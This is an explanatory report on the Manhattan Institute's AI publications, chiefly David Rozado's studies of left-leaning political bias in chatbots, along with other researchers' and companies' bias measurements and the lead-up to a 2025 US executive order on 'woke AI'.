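# The Manhattan Institute on AI: political bias, regulation and competition with China

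## What is the Manhattan Institute, and what has it published on AI?

The Manhattan Institute for Policy Research is a conservative, free-market think tank in New York City. It became known for its work on urban issues such as policing, welfare and schools, and it still works mostly on domestic policy. It describes itself as having three arms: the think tank, the magazine *City Journal*, and the Adam Smith Society, a network with chapters at business schools. Since 2023 the Institute has also published on artificial intelligence. Its best-known work on AI is a series of reports that test whether chatbots lean politically left and whether they treat groups of people unequally. Other authors at the Institute have written proposals on regulating AI and competing with China.

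### History and leadership

Antony Fisher and William J. Casey started the Manhattan Institute in 1978 as the International Center for Economic Policy Studies. Fisher was a British businessman who had already founded a free-market think tank in London, and Casey was a lawyer who later ran the CIA under Ronald Reagan. The institute took its present name in 1981 and launched *City Journal* in 1990.

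The usual evidence that the Institute can turn research into policy comes from New York policing. Rudy Giuliani lost the 1989 mayoral election and then became a regular at Institute lunches and lectures. In spring 1992, *City Journal* devoted an issue to the quality of urban life, with articles on crime, housing and public spaces. Giuliani was preparing to run again, and his campaign asked the magazine's editor, Fred Siegel, to develop tutorials for him. Once in office, his administration adopted "broken windows" policing, which rests on the theory that minor disorder invites serious crime if the police ignore it. It is hard to say how much credit the Institute deserves, because some of the police department's leaders had begun to move that way before Giuliani took office. Whatever influence it had came through a magazine and personal contact with a politician who was already looking for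 ideas.

Reihan Salam, a writer and former executive editor of *National Review*, has been the Institute's president since 2019. Betsy DeVos, Secretary of Education in Donald Trump's first administration, chairs the board. The trustees elected her in May 2025 to succeed the hedge fund founder Paul Singer, who had been chair for 17 years. In its press release, *Former U.S. Secretary of Education Betsy DeVos to Succeed Paul Singer* (2025), the Manhattan Institute credited Singer's tenure with nearly tripling its annual budget, and Salam thanked him for his "generous support".

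### Money and donors

The Manhattan Institute's *Form 990* for 2025, the public tax return that American charities file each year, shows revenue of $25.9 million and expenses of $27.1 million, a shortfall of about $1.2 million. Its audited *Financial Statements* for the same year show a surplus of roughly $330,000 because they include about $1.6 million in unrealised investment gains, which the tax form leaves out.

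The Institute gets nearly all its money from gifts. Contributions brought in $18.8 million, and special events, mainly an annual awards dinner, raised another $6.2 million. Subscriptions, publication sales, royalties and other small items brought in about $209,000, while *City Journal* alone cost $4.7 million to produce, so donors pay for the magazine as well as the research. Board members gave $9.6 million, which the accounts put at about 39% of all contributions.

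The other donors are mostly undisclosed. On its *Research Integrity* page, the Manhattan Institute describes its supporters as individuals, foundations and corporations, and declines to share their names with other organisations. It also says it does no contract research and seeks no government grants. Much of its support has historically come from the financial industry, and its board reflects that. The trustees on the 2025 return include Singer and John Paulson, both hedge fund founders. Bloomberg News reported in 2024 that Singer was a leading backer of the Institute's campaigns against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Those campaigns have the same target as the complaint about "woke AI", a label critics use for AI systems they say favour progressive views on race, sex and politics.

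The Manhattan Institute's donor list is private, so its accounts can't show whether any of its money comes from AI companies or their investors. The Institute does have a documented connection to the industry through a fellow's other job. According to its *Danny Crichton* biography, Crichton, who writes on technology for the Institute, is also a partner at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in science and technology companies. Lux Capital's profile, also titled *Danny Crichton*, confirms the fellowship. His job is relevant to readers of his views on technology policy, but it isn't evidence that Lux Capital gives the Institute anything. The Institute says it holds its fellows to strict conflict-of-interest guidelines.

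### Whose view is it?

The Manhattan Institute says that it "does not take institutional positions on any public policy issue" and that its scholars' conclusions "are their own". A proposal in one of its briefs therefore represents the views of the people who signed it, and its fellows can contradict each other.

The rule has limits. According to the same statement, scholars develop their research agendas with the president and senior staff, so management influences what they study even if it leaves the conclusions to them. The Institute also states broad aims of its own. On its *Tech* page, it champions policies that keep America dominant in technology through "regulatory restraint, energy abundance" and a skilled, entrepreneurial workforce. These aims can fairly be attributed to the Institute, but they do not settle whether Congress should override state AI laws or which models a government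 should test.

The Manhattan Institute reported on its tax return that it spent $330,000 in 2025 on lobbying legislators directly, which suggests that it wanted particular outcomes from them. Filers must report the amount they spent but not the bills they lobbied on, so the figure doesn't show whether any of this lobbying concerned AI.

The Institute's name also appears on three rather different kinds of work:

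- **Reports and issue briefs.** These are the think tank's own publications. They carry named authors, some from the staff and some from elsewhere, and they contain most of the original data and detailed policy proposals on AI. The accounts for 2025 put spending on research and publications at $14.0 million.
- ***City Journal* articles.** The magazine is a quarterly with a printed circulation of about 7,500 copies, and it also publishes online. Brian C. Anderson edits it. Its articles are arguments and journalism, and many come from outside writers who hold no post at the Institute. An article there is evidence that the editors found a view worth printing, and of little more than that.
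- **What fellows do under their own names.** Fellows write for newspapers, post on social media, advise politicians and sit on boards. The governor of Florida, for example, appointed the senior fellow Christopher Rufo to the board of New College of Florida in 2023.

Among the fellows, this last distinction matters most for Rufo, because he helped the White House define "woke AI" for a 2025 executive order. The Institute's tax return for that year lists him as a senior fellow working 40 hours a week, with pay of about $313,000. But his advice to officials is his own political activity, and his job at the Institute doesn't by itself mean that any of its reports support that advice.

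### The AI publications and their authors

The main reports and briefs on AI between 2023 and late 2026 are these:

- **2023:** David Rozado on political and demographic bias in AI systems.
- **2024:** Nick Whitaker on AI policy as a whole, with a short history of the technology and a set of principles for the United States. The Institute summarised it in a release, the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*.
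- **2025:** Rozado on how to measure the political preferences of AI systems.
- **January 2026:** Rozado on whether AI systems are fair when they choose between two people, for instance for a promotion, a college place or an eviction. The accompanying release is the Manhattan Institute's *New Report* (2026).
- **October 2026:** Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer on Chinese AI models, American alternatives and antitrust law, in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

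Rozado wrote three of the five. He works at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, the affiliation the Manhattan Institute gave for him in January 2026. His research has done the most to associate the Institute with AI. Fuller, by contrast, is the Institute's executive vice president. His brief introduces its central idea with "We propose a trade." Under the Institute's own rule, "we" means Gupta, Fuller and Speer, though readers could easily take it to mean the Institute because Fuller is a senior officer there.

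"Tech" is one of eight policy areas on the Manhattan Institute's website, alongside older subjects such as cities, education and public safety. In April 2026 the Institute listed four scholars under it: Crichton, Whitaker, James B. Meigs and Jim Manzi. Whitaker, a fellow, has the clearest AI brief. According to the Institute's *Nick Whitaker* biography, he analyses emerging technology "with a focus on artificial intelligence" and came from a technology and security fellowship at the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation with long ties to the American military. He also founded *Works in Progress*, a magazine about science and economic growth that joined the payments company Stripe in 2022. Meigs and Manzi are senior fellows, and Meigs is also a contributing editor of *City Journal*.

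That list did not include Rozado, Rufo or anyone who wrote the October 2026 brief. The programme also has no obvious budget of its own. The Manhattan Institute's 2025 accounts break down the gifts that donors had tied to particular purposes. The headings include education, policing, a legal policy centre and "Culture and Society", the largest named subject at $3.4 million spent, but not technology. General funds may well pay for the AI work, or a heading such as culture may cover part of it. Several people at the Institute seem to have taken up AI for different reasons, some out of concern about progressive bias and some out of an interest in growth or national security.

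### The technical terms

A **large language model**, or LLM, is an AI system that has learned to predict text. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a passage, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token. A program picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the passage, and repeats the calculation to build up an answer. What the model has learned is stored in its **weights**, billions of numbers that determine how it calculates these probabilities. During training, a computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text with the next token hidden, compares each prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

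This first stage produces a **base model**, which only continues text. Given a survey question about taxes, a base model may answer it, but it may just as easily produce four more survey questions, because one survey question often follows another in the text it learned from. To get a **conversational model**, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a company trains the base model further, typically with examples of good answers and then with ratings that people or other AI systems give to competing answers. The model learns to respond to the user, keep a certain tone, and decline some requests.

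Political bias could come from the mass of text used in the first stage, much of it from the internet, or from the second stage, where a company decides what a good answer looks like and hires people to judge. One way to tell these sources apart is to compare a base model with the conversational model made from it, although base models are hard to survey because they may not answer the question at all.

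**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. Strictly, the term includes the large step of turning a base model into a conversational one, but people more often use it for a smaller, later job, such as a law firm training a model on its own documents. Because the model can already use the language, a fairly small set of examples can change its manner or opinions a good deal, at a cost a single researcher can afford.

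Whether outsiders can do this freely depends on who has the weights. Most of the best-known American models are closed, meaning that customers send text to the company's servers and get text back. The developer of an **open-weight model** publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. The developer cannot take the weights back once they are published. Gupta, Fuller and Speer describe the weights as the "calculations governing the AI model", though more exactly they are the numbers that go into those calculations. Their examples of open-weight models are Qwen and DeepSeek, two Chinese families of models. Cloud companies can also host such a model and compete to sell access to it. Open weights do not necessarily come with the training data, so users may be able to change a model but not see what it learned from.

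**Distillation** is a way to copy ability from one model to another. A developer puts a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model is cheaper to run and often better than if it had been trained on ordinary text alone. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but they object when rivals do it to them. A rival needs only an account and enough questions, not access to the weights, and can look much like an ordinary customer. Gupta, Fuller and Speer note in the Manhattan Institute brief that the leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation.

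## What did David Rozado's reports test, and what did they find?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by mid-December David Rozado was giving it political quizzes. The Manhattan Institute published the results in March 2023 in a short issue brief, *Danger in the Machine*. OpenAI replaced the chatbot he tested long ago, so the brief is now mainly of historical interest, but it introduced the methods and concerns of the later reports.

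### The 2023 brief

Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, such as the Political Compass, which place people on a political scale based on their answers. He typed each question into ChatGPT, entered its reply in the online version of the test, and recorded the result. Fourteen tests classified the answers as left-leaning, and the Nolan Test classified them as moderate. He used the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT for every test except the Pew Research Center's quiz. That version refused to answer some of the quiz's questions, so he used answers from December instead. When he asked ChatGPT directly about its politics, it mostly replied that it had none.

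He also tested OpenAI's content moderation system, a separate model that scores text for hatefulness. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insults, then ran the same set for each group. The system scored insults about women as more hateful than identical insults about men, insults about liberals as more hateful than those about conservatives, and insults about Democrats as more hateful than those about Republicans. Insults about disabled people and black people were rated among the most hateful, and those about Republicans and wealthy people the least hateful. The system gave the old, the poor and the less educated no special protection, so the pattern did not perfectly match progressive priorities. The group named in the sentence accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores when comparing men and women, and about 2% when comparing the two parties.

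In the brief's last experiment, Rozado created RightWingGPT by fine-tuning an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT. He used 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and 224 longer answers, partly inspired by conservative and free-market writers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. A second model rephrased the questions to enlarge the training set. The computing cost less than $300, and the resulting model scored right of centre on tests that Rozado had kept out of the training. So a few hundred examples can move a model's politics a long way, but that doesn't mean OpenAI had moved ChatGPT left on purpose.

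Rozado published *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) in the journal *PLOS ONE*, not through the Institute. He gave 11 tests to 24 conversational models, and most of them scored left of centre on most tests. Five base models scored near the centre, but so did randomly chosen answers, and the base models' replies were often incoherent.

### Four measures of political lean

Orientation tests make a model choose from a fixed set of answers, and Rozado concedes that hardly anyone uses a chatbot that way. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, his January 2025 report for the Institute, he kept the tests but added three measures of text that the models wrote freely (Rozado, 2025). He applied all four methods to 20 conversational models, 6 base models and 2 deliberately slanted models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT.

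The most original measure compares a model's wording with that of American politicians. Researchers had used the idea on newspapers in 2010 and found, for instance, that right-leaning papers tended to write "death tax" where left-leaning ones wrote "estate tax". Rozado collected remarks made in Congress from 2010 to 2022, dropped very common words and procedural ones such as "chairman", and counted every two-word phrase by party. For each phrase Rozado then calculated a chi-squared statistic:

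χ² = (R·d − D·r)² / [(R + D)(R + r)(D + d)(r + d)]

Here R and D are the number of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and r and d are the number of times they used any other phrase. If both parties use a phrase at the same rate, the statistic is zero. It grows as the rates move apart, and for a given ratio of rates it is larger for more common phrases. To remove congressional jargon, Rozado discarded phrases that were not among the 200,000 most frequent in a sample of *New York Times* articles. He also removed the 100 most frequent, many of them city names, and kept the top 1,000 for each party. The Democratic phrases include "gun violence", "minimum wage" and "voting rights". The Republican ones include "illegal immigrants" and "tax increases", but also "fiscal year" and "marine corps", which have little ideological content.

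He then worked out how a model's use of these 2,000 phrases divides up among them, and compared that distribution with each party's. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

For each phrase, p and q are its shares in the two texts, and m is the average of p and q. The sum runs over all the phrases. With logarithms to base 2, the result lies between 0, for identical distributions, and 1, for texts with no phrase in common. At 0, seeing a phrase drawn at random from one of the texts doesn't help you guess which text it came from, while at 1 the phrase always identifies the text. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means its wording is closer to the Democrats'.

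Rozado checked the method on a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. The scores correlated at r = 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match) with the left-to-right ratings of AllSides, an organisation that rates media bias. This is good evidence that the method puts news outlets in roughly the right order, but not that it places neutral correctly, because adding the same amount to every outlet's score wouldn't change the correlation.

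All 20 conversational models came out closer to the Democrats, and so did the base models, though by much less. But RightwingGPT, which Rozado had trained to be right-wing, scored only slightly Republican, while LeftwingGPT scored strongly Democratic. Perhaps LeftwingGPT is the more extreme of the two. Rozado also suggests, though he calls this speculative, that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday speech, as "health insurance" probably is compared with "balanced budget". If so, ordinary prose would score as Democratic, and a score of zero wouldn't mean neutral. The prompts may have added to the problem, because one of the topics he asked about was voting rights, which is also a Democratic phrase, so a model could score as more Democratic by repeating the question.

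Some of the text for this comparison came from requests for policy recommendations. Rozado gave every model 30 prompts on each of 27 topics, for 810 answers per model. For his next measure, he had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each answer as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Every conversational model produced mostly left-leaning recommendations, and the base models leaned the same way, generally by less. Requests for policy ideas tend to invite proposals for government action, which could tilt the answers left even if the model had no bias.

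The sentiment measure covered 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, governors, judges, journalists and foreign leaders. Each model wrote 15 short texts about each person in response to neutral requests, such as one for the most important facts about them. The same OpenAI model marked each text as negative, neutral or positive. Conversational models wrote more positively about figures on the left than about those on the right, and base models showed a much smaller gap in the same direction. Some of that gap could be accurate, since the people on the two sides have different records, and the method can't distinguish a fair unflattering account from an unfair one.

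Finally, Rozado gave every model three political orientation tests, ten times each. The conversational models averaged left of centre on both economic and social questions. The base models scored near the centre, although they leaned mildly left on the other measures. Rozado suggests that their incoherent answers may have added noise.

### From raw scores to a ranking

The four measures use different scales, so Rozado converted each one to a **z-score** before averaging. A z-score is z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is the model's score, μ is the average across all models and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

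This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a model's wording has a divergence of 0.30 from the Democrats and 0.36 from the Republicans. Its score is 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06. If the models' scores average −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02, this model's z-score is (−0.06 + 0.04) / 0.02 = −1.0. The table adds invented results for the other measures, and negative numbers always mean left.

| Measure | Model's score | Average of all models | Standard deviation | z-score |
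|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.02 | −1.0 |
| Policy recommendations | −0.50 | −0.38 | 0.20 | −0.6 |
| Sentiment | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 | −1.4 |
| Orientation tests | −0.30 | −0.34 | 0.20 | +0.2 |
| **Mean of the four** | | | | **−0.7** |

On the orientation tests this model is left of centre, at −0.30, but gets a positive z-score because the average model is further left. If every model's wording score moved 0.10 towards the Republicans, this model's score would become +0.04 and the average +0.06, so its z-score would still be −1.0, although its wording would now be closer to the Republicans'. The combined score therefore places a model relative to the others in the sample and sets no absolute neutral point. The claim that chatbots lean left has to rest on the four raw measures, each of which has a debatable zero. Even the models' order can depend on which other models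 are in the sample, because adding an extreme model changes the standard deviations and therefore each measure's weight.

Rozado ranked Google's Gemma 1.1 2b as the least biased conversational model, followed by xAI's Grok Beta, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7b, Zephyr 7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He describes even these as leaning moderately left. He ranked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the most biased, followed by Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newer models have superseded all of them, so the list is no longer useful for choosing a chatbot.

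Size may also have affected the ranking. The "7b" in a model's name means it has about seven billion weights, and four of the top five models are that size or smaller. From smallest to largest, the three Llama 2 models rank 4th, 9th and 11th, and the two Gemma models rank 1st and 16th. The Claude 3 models show the opposite pattern. Rozado warns that incoherent text can make a base model look more neutral than it is. It might do the same for small conversational models, though he doesn't test for this.

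Rozado acknowledges that a different mixture of measures might produce a different ranking, and that his mostly American approach may not carry over to other countries. The report also relies on OpenAI's models as judges, which is a further weakness. The policy answers and the sentiment were labelled by gpt-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, which ranked as the fourth most biased model. A left-leaning judge might label left-wing ideas as centrist and so hide some of the bias, or it might err in some other way. An older model, gpt-3.5-turbo, matched each reply in the orientation tests to one of the permitted answers. In the 2024 paper, that model's readings agreed with Rozado's own 93% of the time for conversational models but only 56% for base models. The 2025 report gives no such figure for the policy and sentiment labels.

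Still, the four measures have different flaws, and all of them put the conversational models on the left. This makes the direction of the lean fairly believable, but its size is much less certain.

### Where the lean might come from

Rozado does not claim to know what causes the bias. The mild lean of the base models suggests that some of it comes from their training text. Wikipedia is one likely source, because developers routinely train models on it. An earlier report, *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), measured the sentiment that Wikipedia articles attach to 1,628 political terms. In its release on the findings, the Manhattan Institute (2024) pointed out that some of the same associations appear in OpenAI's models and called this "suggestive". The overlap does not show that the models learned these associations from Wikipedia, since both could have absorbed them from the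 press. Rozado later judged that Wikipedia, news articles and academic papers together probably make up only a small part of the training text.

The conversational models' larger lean suggests that later training contributes to it, perhaps because the people who write and rate answers bring in their own views or guess at what their employers want. But the later training could also be neutral, and the gap between conversational and base models could appear only because base models are so hard to measure. In the 2024 paper, Rozado warned readers not to take the results as evidence that companies deliberately put political preferences into their models.

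### What Rozado recommends

The 2025 report's proposals go well beyond asking companies to do better:

- Developers should aim for factual accuracy and keep their models from taking sides on lawful questions of value that divide people along party lines.
- Somebody should fund interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its answers.
- Companies should tell users about a model's political preferences and disclose its training data, design choices and feedback process.
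- AI used for advice in health care, finance or law should carry fiduciary duties, meaning legal obligations to the people who rely on it.
- Regulators could bar misleading advertising about a system's honesty or impartiality.
- Governments and other large buyers could adopt procurement standards for transparency, interpretability and the reduction of bias.
- Independent organisations should monitor the bias of widely used models and publish what they find.

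Legal duties and advertising rules are slightly at odds with the "regulatory restraint" that the Institute champions, though its scholars are free to differ from it. The first item raises a harder problem. In the 2023 brief, Rozado illustrated the line between fact and value by saying that a chatbot may state that vaccines don't cause autism, but should not take a position on abortion, the death penalty or immigration quotas. Those cases are fairly clear, but many political questions mix fact and value. For example, a model that is accurate about the effects of a minimum wage may please one party more than the other.

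### Choosing between two people

The Institute published Rozado's most recent report on AI, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, in January 2026. To test models' decisions instead of their opinions, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in 24 situations. In half of the situations, the person chosen benefited, for example by getting a promotion, a mortgage, a university place or an organ transplant. In the rest, the person chosen faced a harm such as a layoff, an eviction, an arrest or a deportation.

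AI models wrote 50 documents for each situation, such as application letters or managers' assessments. In the gender experiment, each document carried a name and a line stating the person's gender. Every model saw each pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped the second time. A model that judged only the documents would pick the same one both times, and so choose the woman once and the man once. The swap also put each gender first in the prompt equally often.

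| Choice | Who the models picked more often | Effect size (Cohen's h) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, gender stated | Women, 56.4% | 0.26 |
| Favourable, first names only | Women, 54.1% | 0.16 |
| Unfavourable, gender stated | Men, 51.3% | 0.05 |
| Favourable, by order in the prompt | Person listed first, 57.2% | 0.29 |

Cohen's h measures the gap between two proportions, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Each gender experiment had about 24,000 decisions, enough to make even a trivial gap statistically significant, so effect size is more informative than significance here. A 56.4% share for women is a small but not negligible effect. It implies that the model chose the woman both times in at least about 13 of every 100 pairs, whichever document she had. The preference was statistically significant in every favourable situation except the two medical ones, treatment priority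 and the organ transplant.

The gap between men and women almost vanished for unfavourable choices. Men were significantly more likely to be chosen in only one situation, when the models had to decide who was more at fault in a relationship dispute. The models barely spared women from layoffs and evictions, so a simple preference for women doesn't seem to explain the results. The effect of being listed first also faded in the unfavourable cases. Both effects may come from how models respond when they have to pick a winner, but the experiments don't settle that.

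Ethnicity made less difference. Rozado labelled candidates as black, white, Asian or Hispanic and gave them matching names. Most models showed no significant difference in favourable choices. Across all the decisions combined, white candidates were selected slightly less often, with an effect size (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) of 0.035. That gap disappeared when he removed the ethnicity line and left only the names. No model showed a significant difference in unfavourable choices.

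The main limitation Rozado acknowledges is that ten of the tested models wrote all the paperwork, and real applications may contain subtle differences between men and women that the artificial ones lack. The head-to-head format also matters. Rozado's earlier study of résumés, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found a similar preference for women in paired comparisons, but the models scored men and women more equally when they assessed each résumé alone. Employers might therefore avoid much of the problem by having an AI system rate candidates one at a time.

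Rozado wants organisations to repeat each comparison with the candidates in random order and average the results, and to give people a way to appeal. He also wants designers to state which idea of fairness they have chosen. Individual fairness means treating people alike regardless of group, while group fairness means aiming for similar outcomes across groups. The two can conflict, because forcing equal outcomes may mean treating similar people differently. Measures of group fairness can also conflict with each other. Suppose one group repays loans more often than another, and a model sometimes approves defaulters and sometimes rejects people who would have repaid. The model cannot then have the same precision (the share of predicted repayers who do repay), false positive rate (the share of defaulters it wrongly approves) and false negative rate (the share of repayers it wrongly rejects)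 for both groups. Rozado ultimately defers to the law of the place where the system operates.

As a practical compromise, Rozado suggests hiding gender and ethnicity from the model and then auditing the outcomes by group. Names would need to be hidden too, since women kept much of their advantage when only the line stating their gender was removed. He reports no run with neutral names, so it is unclear how much complete masking would help.

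## Do other studies find the same bias, and what has the government done about it?

Other researchers have mostly found the same leftward lean in chatbots as David Rozado did, though they disagree with him about which companies' models lean furthest left. Some also doubt that questionnaires, one of his methods, can measure a model's politics at all. A 2025 executive order, which the Manhattan Institute's Christopher Rufo helped shape, made political neutrality a condition of selling AI to the US government.

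### The trouble with questionnaires

The Political Compass is a test made up of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It has no neutral option, so the person taking it has to agree or disagree with each one. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 papers that had used the test on LLMs, including work by Rozado. In ten of those papers, the researchers had pushed the models to choose one of the permitted answers.

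Without that push, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave none for about a quarter of the statements. In 63 of the 100 failures that they read closely, the model argued both sides. Few of the failures were refusals. Forced answers are weak evidence of bias, because a model that takes a side only under pressure may not take one with ordinary users.

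They then reworded the opening question in ten ways that barely changed its meaning, using two models that answered readily, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. On an economic scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 when they asked how it "perceives" each statement and −3.2 when they asked it to "state" its opinion. Rewording could shift a model's score by more than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020, but both models scored in the libertarian left under every wording.

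In the last experiment, the two models wrote pieces such as blog posts and opinion articles about the same statements. On roughly a third of the statements, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in its own prose. Where these changes affected the economic score, at least two-thirds were from a left-wing position to a right-wing one. The questionnaire probably made the models look more left-wing on economics than they were in their writing. Both models are now very old, and newer ones may well give steadier answers.

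This criticism applies most strongly to Rozado's 2023 brief, because its claim that ChatGPT leaned left relied on questionnaires. In his 2025 report, it applies to only one of the four measures. The other three score text that the models wrote freely, which is close to what Röttger and colleagues recommend. Free-text answers can also be unstable, as GPT-3.5 agreed with 13 statements under some prompts and disagreed with them under others. Rozado's use of many prompts per topic should average out some of that variation.

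*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends a limited use of the Political Compass because its fixed format makes large comparisons practical. It also cites Rozado's 2024 finding that different tests put models on the same side, but this only partly supports the test, since most of the others share the disputed format. A better check is whether a model's score predicts its other behavior. Sakhawat (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared models' questionnaire positions with their mistakes in a classification task that included spotting extreme political bias. The positions did not significantly predict the mistakes. There could still be a link too weak to detect, but an employer or agency shouldn't assume that a left-leaning quiz result means left-leaning work.

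### What counts as neutral?

Any measure of political lean needs a zero point, and people disagree about where to put it. Rozado's wording measure puts it halfway between Democrats and Republicans in Congress. This midpoint is easy to calculate, but it moves whenever either party does.

Public opinion is another possible standard. Its advantage is that the public uses the chatbots, but majorities can be wrong about facts, and they differ from country to country. Expert consensus is a better guide to facts but a worse one to values. Climate scientists agree almost unanimously that humans are warming the planet, while American politicians are divided, so a chatbot that repeats the scientists' view is neutral by the expert standard but left of the midpoint between the parties. On abortion or the death penalty, experts can supply evidence about consequences, but they have no special authority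 over which consequences matter most. Many conservatives also regard universities as left-leaning, so they wouldn't accept academics as judges of neutrality.

Researchers can also avoid picking a centre by testing only whether a model treats mirror-image requests alike. If it writes a persuasive essay for one side, it should write an equally good one for the other. This works well for disputes about values, but where the evidence favours one side, equally persuasive essays may mislead readers.

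### What 10,007 Americans thought

In the largest independent study covered here, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford gave 24 models from eight companies questions on 30 political topics, including school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. They then showed ordinary users the answers in pairs, without naming the models, and asked about the answers' political slant. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 of these judgments.

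Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reported that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats saw one in seven, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. The Democrats' judgments are the most persuasive part of the study, because Democrats had no partisan reason to complain about a chatbot that leaned their way.

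The studies disagree about which companies' models are most biased. People perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, with xAI's second. Google's models had the least perceived slant, and their average ratings were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Rozado's ranking nearly reverses the order for Google and xAI, with two of Google's Gemini models at the most biased end and xAI's Grok Beta near the least biased. The studies measured different things and may have covered different versions of the models. The finding that chatbots lean left is much more consistent across methods than any finding about which company's are worst.

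The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words like "balance" and "complex", and people rated them as less slanted and of higher quality. On the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Under the neutral instruction, a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), the neutral answers "modestly increased" Republicans' interest in using the models. This suggests that companies could reduce the perceived slant with a short instruction, without retraining their models.

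However, perceived slant isn't the same as bias. Hall told Harrison that an answer users think is neutral may not be correct, and that some facts and principles may have to matter more than how slanted an answer seems. This matters less for the 30 topics, which mostly involve trade-offs between values, and the team planned further work on questions with clear factual answers. Hall also warned that constant neutrality could favour the status quo, and said that AI models could not yet predict people's perceptions accurately. That is a problem for anyone who uses one model to judge another's politics, as Rozado did for two of his measures and the companies do in their own tests.

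### The companies' tests and the America First report

OpenAI's test is mainly about how ChatGPT treats a political question, and it doesn't produce a position on a left-right scale. The company introduced it in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It consists of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some neutral and some emotionally charged, according to the summary in the Civic Tech Field Guide. A version of GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults, which Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists:

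- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- offering a political opinion of its own
- covering the sides unevenly
- refusing political questions without good reason

OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on charged ones. GPT-5 scored 30% lower for bias than the company's earlier models. *OpenAI is trying to clamp down on 'bias' in ChatGPT* quotes the company as saying that strongly charged liberal prompts "exert the largest pull on objectivity". This is consistent with a leftward lean, and suggests that part of the lean comes from models going along with liberal users more readily than conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed any political bias, but most requests have nothing to do with politics, so that figure would be tiny even for a fairly slanted chatbot.

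In November 2025 Anthropic released a test of even-handedness that gives a model pairs of prompts, one from the left and one from the right, and checks whether it engages with both equally well and how often it refuses. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Claude graded the answers. Anthropic also had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed although one of them politely failed to do what the user asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on which model grades it. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's concession that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

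Both companies scored their own models, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. In a 2026 post about election safeguards, Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, and reinforces this with standing instructions. The post describes what the company is trying to do, and the 2025 scores don't show how well the chatbots of late 2026 do it.

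The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, published its own report in April 2026. Matthew Burtell, an AI analyst at the institute, said in Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* that models across the industry tend to lean centre-left. He worries more that, because chatbots are also persuasive, a lean could change what people believe about policy. He and his colleagues propose that companies publish how they design their systems, what values they prioritise, how they test for bias and what goes wrong after release. The Fox News article gives neither scores nor the number of models, so it adds much less evidence than the Stanford study does.

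### The 2025 order

Complaints about "woke AI" grew after February 2024, when Google released an image generator that drew America's Founding Fathers as black, Latino and Native American men. Google said it had overcorrected for an older tendency of such tools to favour lighter-skinned people. O'Brien and Swenson (2025), in *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*, describe how the episode became a cautionary tale for Trump's supporters in the technology industry, including David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's top AI adviser.

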